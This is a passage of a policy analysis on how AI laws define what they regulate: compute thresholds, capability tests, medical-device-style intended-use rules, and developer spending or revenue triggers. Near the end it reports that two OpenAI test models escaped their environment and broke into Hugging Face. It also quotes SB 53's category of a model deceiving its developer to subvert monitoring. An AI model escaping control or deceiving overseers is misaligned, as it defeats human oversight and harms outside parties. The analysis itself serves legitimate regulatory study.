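The EU's capability test is relative, since the definition of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64) of the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must take into account:

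- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
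- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations deals mainly with what the model can do. The first three describe how the developer built it, and the last two how widely people use it. Designation can rest on a model's impact as well as its capabilities, so a fairly ordinary model with a very large number of users might qualify. That goes beyond what Maldonado or Sexton has in mind.

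The annex gives no weights or passing score for its criteria, so a developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate it. The developer can at least see the criteria and prepare evidence on each, which a developer facing the NSA's threshold cannot do. Sexton, who wants a similar power in American law, described the Commission's power in May 2026 but did not name any model designated under it.

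### Thresholds in companies' own frameworks

AI companies began writing capability thresholds before governments did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

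OpenAI tests a model with automated evaluations and, where necessary, more detailed work by experts. An internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. If it reaches Critical, they must also be in place during development.

These thresholds are absolute. OpenAI's framework keeps them fixed by measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look only slightly more helpful than the one before, and a series of small improvements could pass the danger level without any single model appearing to cross it.

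The difficulty is deciding when test results amount to "meaningful help". In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. A company can choose to be cautious when it is unsure, but a regulator that imposed the same caution on an unwilling company might have to justify the decision in court, where much would depend on how reliable the tests were.

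### Banning systems by their precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would use capability to decide which systems may exist. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits that it lists. It includes precursors because the government could not enforce a ban on superintelligence alone until somebody had already built it.

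But the earlier the warning sign, the more likely it is that weaker, useful systems also show it. An article in Reason magazine in November argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Over-inclusion also does far more harm here than in a law that only requires testing, because the developer of a harmless model loses it altogether. A legislature that prohibits systems by their traits therefore needs a much more exact list than one that only requires them to be tested. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

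## The case for defining the class by intended use, as medical device law does

Compute and capability thresholds both classify a model without considering its use. Supporters of use-based definitions object that harm comes from how people use a system, so the law should start with that use. The UK government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* compares a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop with a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Both could run on the same model and make mistakes equally often, but only the medical chatbot's mistakes are likely to kill someone, so the government did not want to regulate the two in the same way.

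Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the fraud lies in a link that somebody adds later. If the danger depends on facts outside the model, testers who examine only the model will miss it. Governor Newsom made a related complaint about SB 1047, that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

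Supporters also trust the regulators who already oversee each setting. A banking supervisor knows how to recognize an unfair loan decision, and an aviation authority has decades of accident reports. A new AI agency would have to learn all of this. Use-based definitions also don't become outdated when training methods change. For example, a rule about software that diagnoses strokes needs no revision when somebody finds a cheaper way to train it.

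Few people dispute that a law can define the systems it regulates by intended use when it addresses ordinary harms, such as discrimination in hiring. The disagreement is about whether this also works for the large-scale harms that frontier laws address. Medical device law is the most developed example of a use-based definition.

### What makes software a device in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Articles that achieve their main purpose through chemical action or by being metabolised fall outside the definition and are usually drugs. The definition sets no minimum complexity or ability, so identical products can have different legal status if their makers sell them for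 different purposes. A disclaimer does not by itself determine a product's status, because intended use under FDA regulations depends on the seller's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the product's advertising, design and distribution.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The U.S. Code now excludes five kinds of software function, each described by what it is intended to do:

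- running a health care facility, for example billing, scheduling and stock control
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if this is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease
- keeping electronic patient records, if the software does not interpret them for a medical purpose
- transferring, storing or displaying test results and other device data without interpreting them
- supporting the decisions of health care professionals, under conditions that the next part of this section explains

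Medical device law regulates individual functions within a product. If an app contains both an appointment calendar and a detector for irregular heartbeats, the FDA regulates only the detector, although it may consider how the calendar affects the detector's safety. Frontier AI laws have no equivalent. SB 53 classifies a whole model as either a frontier model or not, regardless of which abilities a customer uses.

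Congress also let the government bring record-keeping, data display or decision support software back into the class if it finds that using a particular function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The government must publish the finding with its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It has to consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, who would use it, how far it is meant to support a professional's judgement, and whether that professional would have a reasonable chance to check the advice. It cannot use this power to regulate administrative or lifestyle software.

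### Decision support that escapes regulation

The exclusion for decision support has the most detailed conditions, because this software comes closest to practising medicine. A function must meet all four:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
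3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Whether software meets them depends largely on its input. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. The FDA accepts that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, and gives examples of what it treats as a pattern, including a series of only five successive heartbeat intervals.

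Under the third condition, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce the rules against some low-risk products. The software must also offer options and leave the decision to the professional. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a function that recommends just that one, provided it meets the other conditions.

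The last condition depends partly on time. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated. If it uses the same data to predict trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it. The agency's reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, which gets worse when a doctor has to act quickly. Supporters of use-based rules have this kind of knowledge about a setting in mind. Someone who tested the two algorithms without knowing about emergency medicine might see no important difference between them.

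Software can also fail this condition because its maker explains too little. The guidance describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device, even though its use is not urgent, because the maker does not disclose which inputs it considers, how independent the training and validation data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. With better documentation, the same algorithm might leave the regulated class. That gives companies a useful incentive to document their software, but a doctor who can check a recommendation may still not do so. The FDA notes only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

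The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds that the current guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

### The Snitem ruling in the EU

European law also starts from the manufacturer's purpose. In *Snitem*, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first decided when stand-alone software qualifies as a medical device (Minssen, Mimler and Mak, *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*). France had required special certification for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of these programs were medical devices and already carried the CE mark, which lets a device circulate throughout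 the EU without further national approval.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* held that software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose; use in a medical setting is not enough. Software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, and warns about interactions or excessive doses, meets that test even though it never acts on the body. Software that only stores or transmits records, or only displays the warnings printed in a drug's instructions, does not. If a program contains both kinds of module, only the medical ones need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between them.

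American law would probably treat the prescription software differently. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that are not devices, as long as the professional can review the basis for the alerts. The same product can therefore be a medical device in France but not in the United States, even though both legal systems define the class by intended use. Legislators who choose this kind of definition still have to decide which purposes matter.

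In July 2026, the CJEU ruled in Diagramm Halbach that a product must also meet a second requirement, which is that it objectively performs a medical function, according to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026). The case concerned blank hospital wristbands, which their maker had advertised as a way to improve patient safety but which only identify the patient. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the test to AI tools that listen to consultations. A tool that transcribes them and drafts a referral letter may be administrative, but one that ranks possible diagnoses is more likely to be a device.

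The new requirement protects manufacturers whose advertising overstates what a product does. It helps less when a product can perform a medical function but its maker declares no medical purpose, because the Court treated purpose and function as two parts of one test. General-purpose chatbots that answer medical questions are an example.

### How a device gets its tier

Once software counts as a medical device, regulators decide how strictly to review it. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices by the controls needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and incident reporting. Class II devices must also meet special controls for their type, such as performance tests, and most manufacturers must show the FDA that their device is substantially equivalent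 to one already on the market. Class III devices, many of which sustain life or carry serious risks, need individual approval, normally based on clinical evidence. A new type of device starts in Class III, but the FDA can move it to a lower class if its risk is low or moderate.

These classes cover everything from bandages to pacemakers, and do not explain how to compare one program with another. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework for that purpose. IMDRF (2014) combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's output for the medical decision. The FDA reproduces the resulting grid, in which IV is the highest level of risk:

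| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Software "drives" management when it guides the next step, as triage does, and "informs" it when the output will not trigger any action soon. The grid is not law, and each country decides whether to use it. IMDRF (2025) adds a much longer set of features for describing a program and linking its characteristics to particular risks.

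The EU's binding version of this approach is Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb instead if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in Class I.

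Rule 11 classifies software only by the harm a decision could cause, and omits the IMDRF grid's other dimension, how much the software contributes to the decision. Read literally, it would put almost any program used with critically ill patients in Class III, even if a doctor consulted it as one source among many. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, accounts for the software's contribution by mapping the grid onto the European classes, with the three cells of the critical row in Classes III, IIb and IIa. It places every cell of the non-serious row in IIa, so a program that informs decisions about minor illnesses is at the lowest IMDRF level but needs an outside assessor in Europe.

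### One stroke app under three schemes

In 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.AI Contact, an app that checks scans for strokes caused by a clot in a large brain artery and alerts a specialist, who may be able to remove the clot if the patient arrives in time. No equivalent device existed, so the agency created a new Class II type, which FDA (2020) defines as image processing software intended to help prioritise and triage medical images. Under the FDA's product code for this type, the software may provide information from its image analysis only for triage and notification.

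Suppose a company has an app of this kind and changes one sentence of its intended purpose:

| Intended purpose | US class | IMDRF level | EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sends brain scans to the specialist on call without analysing them." | Not a device | Outside the grid | Not a device |
| "Flags scans that may show a blocked artery, so that a specialist looks at them sooner." | II | III | IIb under the guidance |
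| "Diagnoses the type of stroke, so that a doctor can choose the treatment." | III by default | IV | III |

The diagnostic version no longer fits the triage type. In the United States, the company would have to show that another existing type covers it or ask the FDA for a new classification, so the product could still end up in Class II with different controls. The other two schemes raise the tier immediately. The company would have to switch the analysis off to sell the version that only sends scans, because the product's design is also evidence of its purpose.

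The real app's error rate shows why the sentence matters. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA data, reports a study of 300 scans in which the app detected 87.8 percent of blockages and correctly cleared 89.6 percent of the scans without one. At that rate, it would miss about 12 of every 100 patients with a blocked artery. The app only sends alerts alongside the hospital's normal procedure, so radiologists would still read those 12 patients' scans as usual, though a specialist would get no early warning. If the hospital relied on the app for the diagnosis, some of the 12 might go untreated. A capability test would not distinguish these two uses, because the algorithm and its error rate would be the same in both.

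A stroke app can be a medical device even without image analysis. The FDA's guidance describes one that reads only the radiologist's written findings and other patient information, then indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. It counts as a device because the decision is specific and urgent. A program that used the same findings weeks later to list ways of preventing another stroke could meet all four conditions and fall outside US regulation. In the EU, it would probably be in Class IIa because it uses a patient's data to inform treatment.

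All of this assumes that hospitals use the software only for its intended purpose. The FDA has had to write to them about this, in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. If doctors start treating the absence of an alert as proof that there is no blockage, they are using the app for a Class III purpose with only Class II evidence behind it, even though its label is still accurate.

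### The EU AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU AI Act uses compute and capability to define its strictest tier for models, but it classifies most AI systems by intended purpose. Its definition of that term closely follows device law: the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Annex III lists eight areas in which particular uses are high-risk:

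- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that uses the same model to recommend films is not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

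An AI system also counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product covered by the EU's product safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessor. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 included medical devices among these products, so a stroke app that Rule 11 places in Class IIa or above would be high-risk.

The Act also has an exemption like the American one for decision support. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or only prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Digital Health Mid-year Review 2026* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk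 classification in the first half of 2026 that also cover exclusions based on intended purpose.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were generally due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody can yet say how well the list works in practice, so the evidence for use-based definitions comes mainly from older fields such as medicine.

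### Is medical approval a fair model for frontier AI?

Some people want to borrow more from medical regulation than its definition of the class. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended FDA-style oversight for foundation models, with approval gates and a requirement that developers prove their models are safe. The FDA is an attractive precedent because it can keep a product off the market until the company produces evidence, which gives companies a strong reason to produce it.

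In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe the FDA's method as "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They think simply copying this method would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. It is hard to say what the regulated product is. The possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. The risks may spread beyond the user. And many companies share the work of building and deploying AI.

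The stroke app's intended purpose determines which patients belong in a study of it, what counts as an error and what to compare the app with. The FDA could check its results against the readings of two neuroradiologists, and also measure whether a specialist heard about a suspected blockage sooner. A general-purpose model has no equivalent set of patients, because its users may ask it for almost anything. No one can run a trial to measure how often it contributes to a pandemic, either. Testers can only measure earlier steps, such as whether it helps a novice plan an experiment. They must then guess how much these steps contribute to the final harm.

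Drugs are a slightly better comparison than devices. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered, so the agency has long regulated products whose uses spread beyond the evidence it reviewed. But a trained professional has to prescribe these drugs, and an overdose usually harms one person. Many AI models are available to anyone with an internet connection, and a person who uses one for a cyberattack can harm thousands of people who never chose to use it.

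Defining systems by intended purpose also works least well against malicious use, because no developer declares that its model is for making weapons. A purpose-based law would have classified MegaSyn as a drug discovery tool even while researchers were using it to design poisons. Device law mostly deals with products that fail during proper use, whereas the frontier statutes are more concerned with models that work well for malicious users or act in ways nobody intended.

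Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI permanently. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the obstacles. A legislature could also define the class by intended use, as medical device law does, without requiring approval. The AI Act already selects systems by their intended purpose but lets the providers of most systems in Annex III assess their own compliance. A legislature could instead require approval for models selected by compute or capability, which would avoid the need for a declared purpose. Regulators would then have to decide what developers must prove about a model without a stated purpose to base that decision on.

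## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

A general-purpose model has no declared purpose, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would start by regulating the company that builds it. Their proposal covers only the most advanced AI, which they say five to ten US companies produce. It does not cover narrow programs, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces.

### Dangers outside the model

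Rules about a developer's models would not require it to protect its training methods. A developer could discover a method that makes models far more capable, guard it badly, and lose it to a foreign government that builds its own models. A law that listed dangerous methods might reveal them. In two similar examples from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company might vet its staff so poorly that an employee sabotages its safety systems, or its leaders might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

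Other dangers come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each could look safe when tested alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Many small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

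A company can also use a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor with too little compute to be regulated. A law that regulates models would have to specify whether the successor, and each generation after it, inherits its predecessor's regulated status. Regulating the company avoids this problem because every generation is already covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's precedent is financial regulation. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with requirements that depend on their size, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. AI companies are more like banks than drug manufacturers because they keep running and updating their models after release.

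### A spending trigger and what follows from it

The proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could choose a different figure, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it still has the difficulties of counting compute.

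They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Spending is also easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities gives a company a reason not to look for them, because its duties begin when it finds one. A spending trigger avoids this problem because it applies whatever the company finds.

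The duties could also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product, so it could not avoid a report by changing the label. Somebody would still have to judge which gains are large.

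Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the duties should be. The options they list range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. One option is a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

### SB 53's revenue test

California already applies a company test, but only to frontier developers, which it identifies by compute. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

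Large frontier developers must have a safety framework in addition to the reports required of every frontier developer. The framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state, normally every three months. An amendment to the bill limited the framework requirement to large developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

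The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law, but the penalties section does not cover smaller developers.

SB 53 comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea in its whistleblower protections. A frontier developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. Its safety framework, by contrast, has to cover only its frontier models. The revenue test therefore exempts smaller companies from the strictest duties without bringing any more models under regulation.

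New York first defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, a change that narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also pay a share of the state financial regulator's costs and, if they are privately or closely held, tell the regulator who owns them, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

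A federal bill would make spending a criterion again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, keeps the 10^26 test and adds two tiers of company, measured together with their affiliates over 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. The sponsors have since revised the bill, and it has not become law.

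### Three companies under three tests

These tests can give opposite answers. Consider three imaginary companies whose revenue and spending stay the same for three years:

| | Small firm | Research lab | Rich firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $30 million | $20 billion |
| Annual spending on AI development | $200 million | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Compute of its largest model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
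| SB 53 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Basic duties | Large developer | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the small firm's final training run costs about $84 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. SB 53 requires the firm to publish a short report and disclose incidents, but exempts it from the safety framework requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would not cover the firm at all, even if its model were dangerous.

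The research lab spends ten times as much and is funded by investors. It may be working on the most advanced model of the three, but California treats it like the small firm because it sells little. The FRONTIER Act places it in the large tier because it has earned $90 million over three years. If it had no revenue, it would fall into the basic tier no matter how much it spent.

Neither law that starts with a compute threshold would cover the rich firm, although its model would be well above the EU's threshold. Anthropic's 2026 models show that this case is realistic. A legislature could cover the rich firm by dropping the model test for companies of its size or, as Anthropic has proposed, by setting a lower compute threshold for large developers.

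### The FDA's attempt to assess companies

The FDA tried something similar with medical software. In July 2017, it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could rely more on its knowledge of a company and less on reviewing each product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the scheme's four parts. The FDA would first appraise the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", based on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether the company acted before problems arose. It would then decide whether each product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if so, and monitor how the product performed in use.

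The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test. In the first, staff revisited products the agency had already reviewed and considered whether an appraisal could replace some of the usual paperwork. They found that a summary of an appraisal left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen one. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company was certified or a full report.

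In the second kind of test, volunteers submitted new products through the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. The FDA reviewed each one normally and planned to compare the result with a mock application based on the company appraisal. Few products were available. The agency had limited the pilot to nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more the same questions. The De Novo route was also a problem because any special controls the FDA set for a participant's device would have applied to every later device of the same type, including those from companies outside the pilot.

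The FDA also could not make participating companies hand over anything the law did not already require. The companies volunteered a lot, but in different forms. The FDA counted more than 250 overlapping measures of performance, such as the number of defects per thousand lines of code or how often the company had to withdraw an update. It learned more from these figures than from the companies' written procedures. But the first appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

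The agency concluded that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought appraisals could shorten individual reviews by covering what a company's products have in common.

In September 2022, the FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot and said the scheme was not practical under its existing legal powers. Those powers tie requirements to a device's class, so a new approach would need an act of Congress. At least one expert had warned the agency of this early on, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

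The FDA's pilot tested how much a regulator can learn by studying a company, and the FDA still needed to examine the products. An AI regulator would probably need to examine models too, since a well-run developer can still train a model with an unexpected ability. The pilot did not test a trigger based on size, because the FDA wanted to give good companies lighter product reviews, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan want to give big companies more duties. Congress could avoid the legal obstacle by giving the AI regulator power over companies from the start.

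### Ways to escape, and duties that miss their target

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to split their spending among subsidiaries. They argue that courts already treat connected companies as one in labour, banking and bankruptcy law, and that so few firms are near the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Whether a subsidiary counts still depends on how the law is worded. SB 53 counts affiliates under direct or indirect control, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

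A genuine spin-off is harder to deal with. Researchers who leave a large lab take their knowledge with them, but their new company starts with a small budget and no affiliates. The words "plans to spend" would cover it as soon as it budgeted $1 billion for a year. Until then, it could train a strong model cheaply without being covered by the law.

Spending is also harder to audit than revenue. If a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses them a third of the time for training and the rest for serving customers, an auditor could count either $1 billion or $3 billion as development spending. The FRONTIER Act's definition prevents some disputes by counting a cost whether accountants treat it as an expense or an investment, but it does not explain how to divide the cost of shared equipment. It also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below a threshold could enter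 a stricter tier by testing its models more thoroughly. These problems matter less for companies that spend many times the threshold.

A company test may also burden large firms with duties for harmless products. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit this burden by counting only research on general-purpose AI, so a retailer could spend billions on product recommendations without being covered. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act limit it further by requiring a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that requirement is also why they do not cover the rich firm in the table. If a legislature drops the model test, it should probably keep the duties for a company's weaker models light.

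Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken the comparison with banks. A developer no longer controls a model once it has released the weights, and the people who modify the model may spend very little. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. A law can at least regulate the decision to release. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report by the time it released them.

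If dangerous abilities become cheap enough for many small groups to develop, a law that regulates large companies will miss most of the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but argue that the leading companies would still create risks of their own and need rules. For everyone else, they consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and admit that they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

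## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the strongest evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits the statement to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, while IT之家 credits it to McCandlish, who added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude needs.

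According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. The figure is therefore roughly comparable with the count in the state laws, which also includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

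Anthropic did not give a total for any single model or say which models were below 10^26. Developers usually keep these totals secret, and McCandlish accepted that even this limited disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that several of the Opus models fell below 10^26 and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. Nesov had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, the earlier estimate was at least three times the actual figure.

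If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, training compute still ranks Anthropic's models fairly well by capability, with the strongest at the top. The disclosure would then show that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to cover every frontier model, but not that compute has stopped tracking capability.

The disclosure matters most for the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but California's SB 53 does not require it to publish a report for a Claude model below the threshold or to include that model in its safety framework. The legislature chose this outcome when it narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover a model trained with, for example, 6 × 10^25 operations.

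### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no California disclosure rule applied and that OpenAI revealed the break-in itself. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 training-compute threshold alone had left the incident unregulated.

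If so, this would be a serious real-world case of under-inclusion. But on the public evidence, compute is at most part of the explanation. OpenAI was very probably a regulated company already, since outside analysts estimated that some of its recent models were above 10^26 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is not publicly known whether the two models in the break-in also exceeded that level. McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

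The statute has another condition. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
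- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to the National Law Review's summary, a catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. As far as is known, the break-in injured nobody and did far less damage than that. Only the fourth category might fit, depending on whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply got past its defences. The incident could therefore have gone unreported even if each model had taken 10^27 operations to train.

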